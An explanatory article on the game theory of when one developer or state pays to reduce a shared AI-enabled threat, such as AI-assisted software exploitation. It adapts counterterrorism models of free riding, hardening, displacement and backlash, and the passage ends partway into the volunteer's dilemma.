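# Unilateral protective action by developers and states against shared AI-enabled threats

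## What does acting alone against a shared AI-enabled threat mean?

A shared AI-enabled threat is a danger that AI creates or increases and that can harm several developers or states at once, though not equally. Examples include automated cyberattacks and AI help with making biological weapons. Unilateral protective action is a step that one party takes at its own expense and that reduces the danger itself, so the others benefit whether or not they contribute. The theory of when a party will take such a step comes from the economics of public goods and of counterterrorism.

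Suppose a payments company, a maker of hospital software and a games studio all build their products on the same open-source library, which is free code that volunteers maintain. Criminals have begun using an AI model to search the library for flaws and write programs that exploit them. The payments company expects to lose $10 million to these attacks in the coming year, the hospital-software maker $3 million and the studio $1 million. Any of the three could hire a team for $4 million to search the library with the same kind of AI model, write repairs and hand them to the maintainers. The repairs would end the danger for everyone.

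The numbers are made up, but the setting is realistic. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, describes companies that depend critically on open-source code but contribute unevenly to its security, while maintainers face a growing stream of reports to check and fix. According to *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), AI tools have made the search for flaws far more efficient and opened it to more people, but human developers still sort the reports, check the hard cases and ship the fixes, and they are struggling to keep pace. Because repair is now the slow part, a firm that paid only for the search and sent the volunteer maintainers a long list of flaws would do little to help anyone.

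### Four responses to the same attackers

The payments company is the hardest-hit party, meaning it expects the largest share of the harm. Paying for the repairs would be protective action.

It could instead wall off its own servers and hire people to watch them. This approach, deterrence by hardening, makes an attack on the company harder and less attractive but leaves the library as flawed as before. The criminals may then turn to the hospitals, a kind of shift that economists who study terrorism call displacement. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that after airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell steeply over the next three years and other hostage-taking rose. Terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings had. Timing alone does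 not prove that attackers moved from one to the other, but the pattern recurred when the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s. Attacks on embassy grounds fell, and attacks on diplomats outside them increased.

Deterrence by threat costs even less. The company announces that it will trace, sue and help to prosecute anyone who attacks it; a state in its place would threaten sanctions or a counterattack. The threat protects only the party that makes it, and only from attackers who believe they can be found. But if the company carries out its threat and the lawsuit breaks up the gang, the other two firms are safer too, so the lawsuit counts as protective action. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, treat retaliation against a state that sponsors terrorists like a preemptive strike, because both let other targets free ride.

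Last, the company can do nothing, and either absorb the loss or hope that another firm pays.

The counterterrorism papers use some of these words differently, and they use "protective" in nearly the opposite sense. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler write of "defensive or protective countermeasures" when they mean metal detectors and fortified embassies, and they do the same in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures* (2009). Sandler and Arce also use "protective" for measures that divert an attack or limit its damage, and they call hardening one's own targets "deterrence". In this literature, a "protective" measure guards the party that pays for it and sometimes leaves a neighbour worse off. These papers call a measure that benefits everyone "proactive", "preemptive" or "offensive".

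### Public goods and free riding

The repaired library is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. The studio's use of the repaired code leaves just as much of it for the hospitals, and nobody can stop the studio from downloading it. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an essay on climate negotiations, points out that beneficiaries have little reason to pay if they do not have to. Enjoying the good while others pay for it is called free riding. A government can get around this problem within its own country by supplying the good itself, but no such authority exists between countries.

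In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. Refusing to pay is dominant for the studio, which would spend 4 million dollars to save 1 million, and for the hospital-software maker, which would save only 3 million. The payments company has no dominant strategy, because it would rather keep its money if another firm paid. But it can work out that neither of the others will pay, so its best choice is to spend 4 million to save 10 million. The payments company therefore pays, and the other two benefit for free. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no firm would gain by changing only its own choice.

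The outcome changes if the harm is equal. If each of the three firms expected to lose 3 million dollars, none would pay 4 million for the repair, even though together they would lose 9 million without it. This is also an equilibrium, and it is bad for all three firms. In the first version of the case, the library gets repaired because the harm is unequal. The payoff tables in the counterterrorism literature also depend on whether the harm is unequal.

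A company may leave a shared flaw unrepaired if it can protect itself more cheaply. Suppose the payments company could cut its own expected loss from 10 million dollars to 2 million by spending 1 million on hardening its servers. Its total cost, including the remaining expected loss, would be 3 million, less than the cost of the repair, so the library would stay broken. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, found a similar incentive in their models of governments that can choose deterrence, preemption or both. The governments favour deterrence and end up worse off than if they had acted against the threat itself. Governments usually undersupply proactive policies because these tend to benefit all potential targets alike, and often oversupply defensive ones because much of the benefit goes to the government that pays.

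The developer of the AI model that the criminals use is a fourth party, not counted so far. It might be able to cut off the criminals' access, which would also be protective action, but it bears none of the 14 million dollars of expected loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem, which is that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms when those harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and when they fall on third parties.

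### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

Whether one party can succeed alone depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts, and under the weakest-link rule only the smallest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into one wall (sum), on the height of that wall at its lowest point (weakest link) or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest (best shot).

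If one of three parties makes an effort of 9 and the others make none, what the lone actor achieves depends on how efforts combine. It achieves something when the sum counts, which is 9. It achieves everything it set out to achieve under the best-shot rule, where the largest effort counts, which is also 9. It achieves nothing under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest effort counts, which is 0.

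AI-enabled threats include examples of each. If a library contains thousands of minor flaws, every company's repairs add to the total. If it contains one grave flaw, a single party can do the whole job by finding it and publishing the fix, and a second discovery adds nothing. The Resources essay gives asteroid deflection as the pure case, since one country could do it and would have every reason to. Suppose instead that three AI developers have models that can write working attacks. Two screen their users and close suspicious accounts. The third releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot cut off a user. Attackers will use that model, and further care by the other two developers will not stop them. Eradicating smallpox had the same structure because it required the cooperation of every country, including Somalia, where the last endemic case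 occurred in 1977.

The mathematics shows who pays. In Varian's model with two parties, party *i* receives a value *v<sub>i</sub>* if the system holds and pays *c<sub>i</sub>* for each unit of its effort *x<sub>i</sub>*. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)) *v<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*,

where *P* is the probability that the system holds and *F* is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of the two efforts. Each party wants effort to rise until one more unit costs as much as it returns to that party alone, that is, until *v<sub>i</sub>P*′ = *c<sub>i</sub>*. When efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost therefore wants the most protection. It supplies all of it, and the other, finding more than it would have paid for, supplies none. Varian obtains the same result for the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule the party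 with the lowest ratio sets the level, because effort beyond what the least interested party makes is wasted.

In this model, even a willing lone actor does too little, because it weighs only its own *v<sub>i</sub>*, whereas the best outcome for both parties would count *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>. It may also be the wrong party for the work. The payments company might pay 4 million dollars for repairs that an AI developer with its own security team could make for half as much, because the payments company has more to lose. Varian finds that when parties' costs differ, adding parties makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up, but less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest effort. This result is uncomfortable for AI, since each new developer with a dangerous tool adds another chance of a careless release.

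A party that could succeed alone may still not try. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in a public good tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a party that reduces its effort harms itself along with the others, whereas under the best-shot rule each party can hope that somebody else will make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where players moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. The asteroid example was more optimistic about acting alone, probably because a country that would lose everything takes too great a risk by waiting for another to act. In Varian's model, the shortfall under the weakest-link rule disappears entirely only when all parties are alike. A developer that expects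 little harm from its own open release, for example, has little reason to be as careful as the others.

Many real problems mix the rules. One party can write a software patch for everyone, for example, but each organisation has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to update their software, points out that attackers can learn from a patch where to look. In its example, Microsoft announced a patch for a flaw in SharePoint, a file-sharing tool, and within days Chinese state attackers were exploiting a similar flaw that the patch had not closed. A firm that never installs a patch may be in more danger after it is published than before.

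The rule also depends more on the action than on the threat. Once a careless developer has released a dangerous tool, restraint by other developers is futile, but any of them can still fix the flaws the tool exploits.

### AI safety as a global public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked how far these ideas apply to AI. The paper came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and its co-authors included researchers at Chinese universities. It starts from the free-rider problem, in which a company bears the cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety.

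Blomquist and colleagues then match the three rules to kinds of work. Common standards for safety assessment need broad contributions that add up, or developers may move to wherever the rules are lighter. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are only as strong as the weakest link, since unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone. Advances in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, could come from a single best effort. They also use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they will supply a public good whatever others contribute. The payments company is a small example, and a great power might be a large one if it enforced safety standards for its own sake and others benefited too. But they caution that uncoordinated moves by great powers can also feed a race between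 them.

The fit is poor in several places, by the paper's own account. Calling safety a duty of the whole world may weaken the demands on the few developers and states that have the most power over it. Safety work is also hard to separate from work on capabilities. Testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms are fairly distinct from it, but alignment research often requires, and may produce, more capable systems. The invented case has the same problem. A model that finds flaws for the repair team will also find them for the criminals, so the payments company can publish its fixes but perhaps not its tool.

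Even if the findings of safety research are open to all, the research requires computing power and specialised talent, which are scarce and can be withheld by those who have them. A company that must give its safety advances away also has less reason to pay for them. Blomquist and colleagues add the fairness objection that developing countries may see safety requirements as a brake on their growth, as many saw limits on emissions.

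These are serious reservations about treating "AI safety" as one large public good, a term the paper uses for problems ranging from biased systems to catastrophic accidents. They apply less to a single repair to shared code, which fits the definition of a public good almost perfectly. The paper is a conceptual analysis with a research agenda, and it cannot be used to predict when a particular developer or state would act because it has no payoff model and does not measure who has paid for what.

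### A theory built for terrorism

The payoff models that do make such predictions describe governments and terrorists. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's 2009 paper treats each country as a single decision maker and assumes that preemptive efforts add up, so a unit of effort by either country reduces the common threat equally. An AI developer, unlike these governments, competes with the other potential victims for customers and may have built the tool that the attackers use. Protection may also depend on the best or the weakest effort instead of the total. The attackers also differ. Terrorists by definition have a political aim and an audience to frighten, while a criminal with an AI model may want only money and may respond differently to hardening or threats.

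Applying the theory to AI is therefore an inference, which has to be tested against what developers and states do. It gains support if those with the most to lose pay for measures that help everyone, while those less exposed protect only themselves. If developers with little at stake pay just as readily, to gain reputation, sales or a regulator's goodwill, then unequal harm does not explain their actions.

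## Why would the hardest-hit party act while others only deter?

The prediction that the hardest-hit party acts alone rests on a comparison of losses and gains that Sandler and Arce set out in their 2003 survey. In their example, the United States and the European Union face the same terrorist group, and each can strike at it or do nothing. Each strike takes 6 from the side that carries it out and gives each side 4, because a weaker group is less dangerous to both. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the net gain of the party on the left, and the second is that of the party at the top.

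| | European Union acts | European Union does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| United States acts | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| United States does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each strike gives both sides 4 but subtracts 6 from the striker's total. If both strike, each ends with 2. If only one strikes, it ends with −2 and the other with 4. Doing nothing is the dominant strategy for both, since it yields 4 instead of 2 if the other side strikes and 0 instead of −2 if it does not. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither acts, and both end with 0 when they could have had 2.

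Sandler and Arce then assume that the United States is the terrorists' favourite target. An American strike is now worth 8 to the United States and still 4 to the European Union. A European strike is still worth 4 to each.

| | European Union acts | European Union does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| United States acts | 6, 2 | 2, 4 |
| United States does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Striking is now the dominant strategy for the United States, which gets 6 instead of 4 if the European Union acts and 2 instead of 0 if it does not. Doing nothing is still dominant for the European Union. The United States therefore strikes alone and gets 2, while the European Union gets 4.

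This is still too little action, because the two sides together gain 6 and would gain 8 if both struck. The European Union would lose 6 by striking and gain only 4, since half of the strike's 8 in benefits would go to the United States. It therefore has no reason to strike unless the Americans compensate it.

The decision whether to act at all has the same defect. With a cost of 6 and a European benefit of 4, an American strike is worthwhile for the two sides together if the United States gains more than 2. But the United States will not strike on its own account unless it gains more than 6. If its gain is between 2 and 6, nobody strikes, even though a strike would bring a net benefit to the two sides together.

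This argument is an instance of Olson's privileged group, in which one member gains enough to provide a public good alone. That happens when *sV* > *C*, where *V* is the total benefit, *s* is the largest member's share of it and *C* is the cost. In the first table, the total benefit of a strike is 8 and each side's share is half, so each gains 4, which is less than the cost. In the second, the total is 12 and the American share is two thirds, so the United States gains 8, which is more than the cost. The concentration of the benefit matters as well as its size. If three equally exposed parties divided the same total of 12, each would gain 4, and none would act.

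An actor can also get a large share of the benefit by choosing where to direct its effort, even if it isn't attacked more often than others. Sandler and Arce point out that a government that infiltrates a terrorist group can use the intelligence before anyone else and will pick the groups that threaten it most. They therefore expect such work to fit the second table more often than the first. They also suggest that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government had to do something decisive to keep its legitimacy, which is another kind of private benefit. A company that repairs shared code can likewise start with the parts its own products depend on.

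The game changes if doing nothing leaves both sides under siege, at a loss greater than 2. Even equally exposed parties would then rather act alone than see nobody act, but each would still prefer the other to do it, so the payoffs do not determine who will. The game also changes if a strike works only when both sides join in. Sandler and Arce give each side 2 for a joint strike, while a side that strikes alone loses 4 and achieves nothing. Both sides then act or neither does, and being hardest hit is no reason to go first.

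### Deterrence as a third choice

Parties can also harden their own defences, which makes action harder to justify. Arce and Sandler added deterrence to the choice between acting and doing nothing in their 2005 paper. The following numbers only illustrate how this changes the result. The strike still has a cost of 6 and a benefit of 4 to each party, while hardening brings 6 to the party that does it and costs every party 4. That cost of 4 can represent spending for the party that hardens and attacks diverted to the other party.

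| | Other party acts | Other party does nothing | Other party hardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party acts | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | −6, 6 |
| One party does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| One party hardens | 6, −6 | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other party does, hardening yields 2 more than doing nothing, and doing nothing yields 2 more than acting. Both parties therefore harden and end at −2. Both would do better if they did nothing, and better still if they both acted. A party that acts while the other hardens gets the worst result, −6, because it bears the burden of the strike and also receives the attacks that the other's hardening diverts.

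Now let one party gain more than 4 from its own action. It no longer acts as soon as that benefit exceeds the cost of 6, because hardening would have given it a net gain of 2. Its benefit has to exceed 8. The United States of the earlier table, with a benefit of exactly 8, would be indifferent between the two. With a benefit of 10, the hardest-hit party does act:

| | Other party acts | Other party does nothing | Other party hardens |
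|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest-hit party acts | 8, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Hardest-hit party does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| Hardest-hit party hardens | 6, −6 | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

Acting is now the dominant strategy for the hardest-hit party, and hardening is dominant for the other. The hardest-hit party gets 0, the same as if neither had done anything, and the other gets 6. The hardest-hit party acts because the other will harden regardless, and hardening as well would leave it with −2. Their combined payoff rises from −4 to 6, but it would be 10 if both acted.

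Arce and Sandler similarly concluded that a government that suffers far more than its share of the attacks may stop relying on defence. They find it ironic that terrorists can help governments out of a coordination problem by favouring some targets over others.

The threshold of 8 applies only if the party must choose between hardening and acting, for instance because it has one budget or one security team. If it can do both, the effects in this illustration add up. The hardest-hit party then hardens and also acts once its benefit from acting exceeds 6, while equally exposed parties still only harden.

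Sandler and Arce's survey contains another game in which the hardest-hit party acts while the other only deters. In this one, the terrorists also choose between attempting a spectacular attack, on the scale of September 11, and an ordinary one. The United States and the United Kingdom each decide whether to harden or to act. A spectacular attack is certain to fail only if both act. If one acts and the other hardens, there is a probability *p* that the attack hits the country that acted. If both harden, it succeeds against the United States, which the terrorists prefer as a target. *S* is the damage, and *C* is the extra cost of acting rather than hardening.

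The United Kingdom never gains by acting against a spectacular attack, because as long as it hardens, the attack goes elsewhere. The United States loses *S* if it hardens too and expects to lose *pS* + *C* if it acts, so it acts alone when (1 − *p*)*S* > *C*. Suppose the damage *S* is 20, the extra cost *C* is 6, and acting alone halves the attack's chance of success (*p* = 0.5). The United States then expects to lose 16 by acting and 20 by hardening, so it acts. If the United Kingdom also acted, it would pay 6 and remove the remaining expected damage of 10, but only the United States would benefit from that reduction.

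For ordinary attacks, by contrast, Sandler and Arce assume that guarding every possible target costs more than pursuing the plotters, who take fewer precautions than the planners of a spectacular attack. They also assume that action by one country is enough. Under these assumptions, both countries act and one wastes its effort. So the cost of defence matters as well as the size of the harm, and a party may act simply because protecting itself would be so expensive.

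### Why the costliest party to defend tends to act

The illustration above wrongly assumes that hardening sends the same volume of attacks to the neighbour even if somebody has just broken up the group. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009) address this by modelling the decisions in two stages. Two countries first choose how much to spend on action against a common terrorist group. Then, knowing how much of the threat remains, they choose how much to spend on defence. The model is easiest to follow backwards, since each country bases its first decision on what it expects to happen in the second stage.

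By the second stage the remaining threat, *T*, is fixed. Defence only affects where attacks land. If the countries' defences are *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the probability that an attack hits country 1 is

*p* = *α* + (1 − *α*) *a*<sub>2</sub> / (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>).

The term *α* measures the terrorists' bias towards attacking country 1. If the two countries have equal defences, each receives half of the attacks when there is no bias, and country 1 receives 60 per cent when the bias is 0.2. Each country adds to its defences until another unit would cost as much as it saves.

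Suppose there is no bias and a unit of defence costs country 1 three times as much as country 2, perhaps because country 1 has longer borders and more ways in. In equilibrium, country 1 buys a third as much defence as country 2 and suffers three quarters of the attacks. Each country's defence spending equals 3/16 of *T*. Counting both damage and defence, country 1 therefore loses 15/16 of *T* and country 2 loses 7/16. The spending shifts attacks between the countries without reducing their total, so two countries that minimised their joint losses would spend nothing on defence.

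In the first stage the countries decide how much of the threat to remove. Each unit they remove is worth 15/16 to country 1 and 7/16 to country 2, because it reduces what they lose to the threat and spend on defence. If action costs both the same and its returns diminish, country 1 removes more of the threat until the next unit would cost 15/16. That unit would save country 2 only 7/16, so country 2 spends nothing. Country 1 acts because it gains more when less defence is needed. But each unit saves the two countries 22/16 in total, and country 1 ignores country 2's share, so it removes less of the threat than would minimise their combined costs.

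Country 1 may act even if removing a unit of threat costs it more than it would cost country 2. In this example, it still acts as long as the difference is less than 1/2. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler compare this to comparative advantage in trade, where a country may export a good that its partner makes more cheaply if its disadvantage in other goods is greater. A joint plan would give the job to whichever country could do it at the lower cost.

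Bias in targeting has a similar effect. Suppose defence costs the two countries the same, but the terrorists have a bias of 0.2 towards country 1. Country 1 then loses 0.8 of *T* and its neighbour loses 0.6, so country 1 again gains more from each unit of threat removed.

Interests abroad matter because an attack that country 1 deflects may hit its own citizens or property in country 2. If country 1 values a unit of damage at home at *θ* and a unit of damage to its interests abroad at *δ*, the effective cost of its defence is *c* / (*θ* − *δ*), where *c* is the price of a unit of defence. If damage abroad counts half as much as damage at home, the effective cost doubles. Action against the attackers, by contrast, protects people in both places. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that about 40 per cent of transnational terrorist attacks were directed at American interests, usually in other countries.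 An agency responsible only for security at home may therefore overspend on defences that push attacks towards Americans abroad.

The model changes Olson's argument by measuring a party's stake as what it would still lose after protecting itself as well as it could. This is why the payments company in the invented case, which initially had the most to lose, left the library unrepaired once it could harden its own servers cheaply. The model is about countries with borders, but if its reasoning extends to AI developers, one whose products run inside thousands of customers' systems, which it cannot wall off, should be more willing to act than one that runs everything on its own servers, even if both expect the same number of attacks.

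Bandyopadhyay and Sandler tested whether their result held under different assumptions. If countries choose their defences first, one may deliberately overspend on defence to leave the action to the other, but the country with higher defence costs still tends to act. If the cost of action rises with its amount, both countries may act, and the one with higher defence costs does at least as much when their costs of action are similar. If defence also weakens the terrorists, for example because guards capture some of them, the conclusion remains broadly the same. When action comes before defence, the smaller threat also leads both countries to waste less on defence.

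Bandyopadhyay and Sandler then compare the model with real countries. The United States and the United Kingdom are favourite targets with long coastlines, large interests abroad and the means to act at a distance, and both acted after 2001. Switzerland and Austria have easily defended borders and little ability to use force abroad, and neither joined the campaign. India fits the model less well. It is the main target of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, and is expensive to defend, yet it took no action on Pakistani territory after the attack on Mumbai in November 2008. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that the potential harm from acting there was extremely high, perhaps infinite, because it could have started a nuclear war.

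That explanation is sensible, but it also shows how easily the model can be made to fit a country that does nothing. The paper doesn't measure the costs of defence or action, but infers them from geography and military strength respectively. Its example countries are illustrations, chosen when the outcomes were known. A proper test would estimate both costs before anyone had acted.

Sandler and Siqueira (2008) point out in *Games and Terrorism* that many measures against a common threat need to be taken only once, while defences cost money in every period that the threat lasts. A comparison over a single year will therefore make defences look cheaper than they are. This applies less to software, where fixing one flaw does not prevent the next from appearing.

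### Does hardening really move attacks elsewhere?

The illustration and the two-stage model both rely on displacement. Das and Roy Chowdhury (2008), in *Deterrence, Preemption and Panic*, object to assuming displacement. In their own model, the terrorist organisation decides how much effort to direct at each country by weighing the damage it can do against its costs. Some of those costs, such as training camps, are shared across attacks on every country.

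When one country strengthens its defences, the organisation attacks it less and uses less of these common resources. The effect on other countries depends on how the cost of each additional unit of those resources changes as use grows. If each additional unit costs more than the last, cutting back lowers the cost of attacking the other countries, and attacks shift to them. If the cost is constant, nothing changes for the others. If each additional unit costs less, cutting back makes the remaining attacks more expensive, and the others become safer too.

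This matters for AI-enabled crime, where the expensive part may be building a tool that can then attack thousands of victims. If enough potential victims harden their defenses, the tool may no longer be worth building, so hardening would also protect others. The older assumption that hardening diverts attacks to others is more plausible when a gang has a fixed number of skilled people who must choose between victims. The counterterrorism models don't show which description fits a given threat.

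Action by one party is also less certain to discourage action by another than the payoff tables suggest. Das and Roy Chowdhury distinguish two cases by how fear responds to terrorism. If each additional unit of terrorist effort does less harm than the one before, each reduction in that effort makes the next one more valuable, so one country's action can give another more reason to join. If fear spreads so strongly that each additional unit does more harm, one country's action makes further action less valuable, which gives others an incentive to free ride. In a mixed version, the countries can end up on the brink of panic, where any reduction in action would cause a drastic rise in attacks, so each has a reason to keep up its contribution without any agreement.

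Their analysis nevertheless supports the claim that countries with costlier defences act more. They assume that terrorists target all countries equally and, for simplicity, that hardening one country does not divert attacks to another. If two countries can act at the same cost, the one with more expensive defences still hardens less and acts more, so displacement cannot be the only reason for the result. Countries that cooperate also act more and harden less than countries that decide separately, as long as the level of attacks does not change which of the two kinds of fear applies.

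### When others undo the work

A party that stays out can undo what the acting party achieves, as well as divert attacks towards it. Sandler (2005), in *Collective versus unilateral responses to terrorism*, gives freezing terrorists' assets and refusing to negotiate over hostages as examples of measures that non-participating countries can undo. The hardest-hit party can achieve little by taking such measures alone, however willing it is to act. If it freezes every terrorist account in its own banks, terrorists can keep their money in another country.

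Sandler and Arce describe a more deliberate version, from work by Lee in 1988. A government tacitly agrees to let a terrorist organisation operate from its territory as long as the organisation does no damage there. This refuge makes other governments' action less effective, whereas free riding would leave the benefit of that action intact. In Lee's model, accommodation serves the individual country better than doing nothing or retaliating, and the result is again a prisoner's dilemma.

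These difficulties largely disappear when only one party is at risk. Sandler notes that decisive action against domestic terrorism avoids them because the government that acts receives the benefits and has no foreign partner to wait for. Sandler and Siqueira give France's destruction of the group Direct Action as an example. Sharing a threat with others can therefore make the hardest-hit party less active than it would be if it faced the threat alone.

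### Backlash against the actor

Action may also provoke new attacks on the party that takes it. In Rosendorff and Sandler's 2004 model, harsh measures create grievances and help terrorists recruit. The later two-stage model leaves this effect out, though the paper presenting it acknowledges that excessive or brutal action could increase terrorism.

Backlash raises the benefit that the hardest-hit party needs before it will act. In the illustration with three choices, that benefit had to exceed 8. If retaliation lowers the actor's payoff by 3, the threshold rises to 11. A party with a benefit of 10 then hardens instead, because hardening nets it −2 and acting would net it −3. The other party's payoff falls from 6 to −2, and together they end up 10 worse off than they would be without the threat of retaliation.

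Some evidence comes from April 1986, when the United States bombed Muammar Qaddafi's compound in Libya in response to an attack on a Berlin discotheque that his government had allegedly supported. A statistical study by Enders and Sandler, cited in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's 2023 survey, found that terrorist attacks on American and British interests rose sharply in the three months after the raid. The American aircraft had used British bases, so the backlash reached a country that had only helped. Attacks returned to their earlier average in about a year, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler take this as a sign that the backlash was short-lived.

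The same figure can support a less favourable reading. Attacks fell back to their earlier average, but the survey reports no fall below it, which one would hope to see if the raid had removed part of the threat. This does not prove that the raid failed, because the comparison cannot show how many attacks there would have been without it. But it is hard to treat the raid as a clear case of one country bearing the burden of protecting everyone. The survey also reports a similar pattern of backlash after Israeli retaliatory raids on Palestinian groups.

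When retaliation falls on everyone, other parties may want the hardest-hit party not to act. In the illustration, each of them gains 4 from its action. If the action drew recruits who did more than 4 of damage to each of them, they would be worse off, and the action would no longer be a public good.

The objection applies mainly to action against people. Arresting a gang or bombing a training camp creates someone with a grievance, but repairing a flaw in shared software hardly does. Publicly exposing a state's hackers falls in between, since those hackers may then target the AI developer that exposed them. The risk of retaliation therefore gives a party that can choose how to act a reason to prefer repairs to attacks on the attackers, regardless of which would do more good.

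### Voters who choose a less active leader

All of these models treat a country as one decision maker. Sandler and Siqueira warn that conclusions in this field may change drastically when the players do. Siqueira and Sandler (2007) give an example in *Terrorist backlash, terrorism mitigation, and policy delegation*, where voters in two threatened countries choose the leaders who then decide how much to act.

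The game has three stages. Voters in each country elect a leader, the leaders choose their levels of action separately, and the terrorists respond. One terrorist group threatens both countries, and action by either reduces the chance that it will launch a campaign. Another group may then attack in protest, and it tends to choose the country that has acted more harshly. If the countries' efforts are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, the probability that the protest attack hits country 1 is

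½ [1 + (*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>) / *ψ*],

where *ψ* is larger when the second group's choice depends more on old grudges that the countries cannot predict. With equal efforts, the risk is one half for each. If *ψ* is 10 and the efforts are 6 and 2, the more active country faces a risk of 70 per cent.

A country that does less gains because the other country makes up part of the difference and becomes the more likely target of the protest attack. Voters cannot set the level of action themselves, but they can choose the leader who does. They elect someone who worries about backlash more than they do when action raises the risk of backlash by at least as large a percentage as it lowers the risk of a general campaign.

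When backlash is weak or does little damage, voters instead elect someone who worries about it less than they do, and in the model this leads to less action. This is because a leader's concern about backlash also covers the loss from suffering both kinds of attack together. If backlash is hardly a danger, a leader who worries more about that combined loss will work harder to prevent the general campaign, so voters who want to do less avoid such a leader.

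In both cases, voters in the other country reason the same way. Both countries therefore act less, the general threat grows, and voters end up worse off than if each electorate had chosen someone who shared its preferences. Siqueira and Sandler's result holds only if voters take backlash seriously enough. It is enough for the loss from both kinds of attack, weighted by the voters' own concern, to be at least as large as the loss from the general campaign alone.

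The assumptions about voters are demanding. Voters must foresee how a foreign government will respond to their choice of leader, and one typical voter has to represent the majority in each country. Siqueira and Sandler point to Spain, where voters removed the governing party after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 and the country later withdrew its troops. Many Spaniards believed that the government's stance against al-Qaida had brought the attack on them. But the government had also wrongly blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, which gave voters another reason to remove it. The election is consistent with voters fearing backlash, but it does not show that they were trying to shift the work to another country.

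In Siqueira and Sandler's model, the hardest-hit party also has less reason than others to choose a weak leader. Voters there pick a leader whose preferences differ from their own only because of how the other country will respond. If the other country will never act, a less active leader can't free ride on its efforts or shift the backlash onto it, so voters do best with a leader who agrees with them. The hardest-hit party is in this position in the payoff tables, where the less exposed party does nothing or hardens no matter what the hardest-hit party does.

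Delegation should therefore do the most damage among parties with similar and fairly large stakes, where each can expect another to make up for what it doesn't do. Siqueira and Sandler write that most of the effort in Afghanistan fell on the United States and the United Kingdom, with token help from Canada, Australia and Denmark. A British voter could reasonably hope that a less active government would leave more of the work to the Americans, but an American voter hoping to leave more to the British could have counted on far less capacity.

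## Does anyone act when no party clearly gains by acting alone?

In the payoff tables, the hardest-hit party acts alone because it is the only one whose gain from acting exceeds the cost. If several parties would each gain enough to act alone, the payoffs don't determine which of them will act, or whether any will.

Suppose two firms rely on the same flawed library. Each expects to lose $8 million to attacks, either could pay $4 million for the repairs, and neither has a cheaper way to protect itself. The table gives each firm's gain in millions of dollars, compared with leaving the library unrepaired.

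| | Other firm repairs | Other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| One firm repairs | 4, 4 | 4, 8 |
| One firm waits | 8, 4 | 0, 0 |

If a firm were sure the other would wait, it would pay, spending 4 million to save 8 million. But it would rather wait while the other pays. Neither firm has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria, in which one firm pays and the other waits. If the firms cannot agree beforehand, both may pay, which wastes 4 million, or both may wait, which leaves the library broken.

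The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), which analysed situations where one volunteer can supply a good for everybody and all lose if nobody volunteers. He connected them with the diffusion of responsibility that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968, in which each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help.

### How often nobody acts

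Since the two firms are alike, neither has a reason to expect the other to be the one that acts. Game theorists therefore look for a mixed equilibrium in which each party acts with the same probability. The parties need not choose at random, because the probabilities can also describe how unsure each is about what the others will do.

Let *N* be the number of parties, *U* the benefit to each if somebody acts, *K* the cost of acting and *q* the probability that any one party waits. Acting brings *U* − *K* for certain. Waiting brings *U* unless the other *N* − 1 parties all wait too, which happens with probability *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>. A party leaves its choice open only if acting and waiting are worth the same to it:

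*U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup>), which gives *q*<sup>*N*−1</sup> = *K*/*U*.

Each party therefore waits with probability (*K*/*U*)<sup>1/(*N*−1)</sup>. The probability that all *N* of them wait is this number raised to the power *N*, or

(*K*/*U*)<sup>*N*/(*N*−1)</sup>.

With a benefit twice the cost, as for the two firms, the results are as follows.

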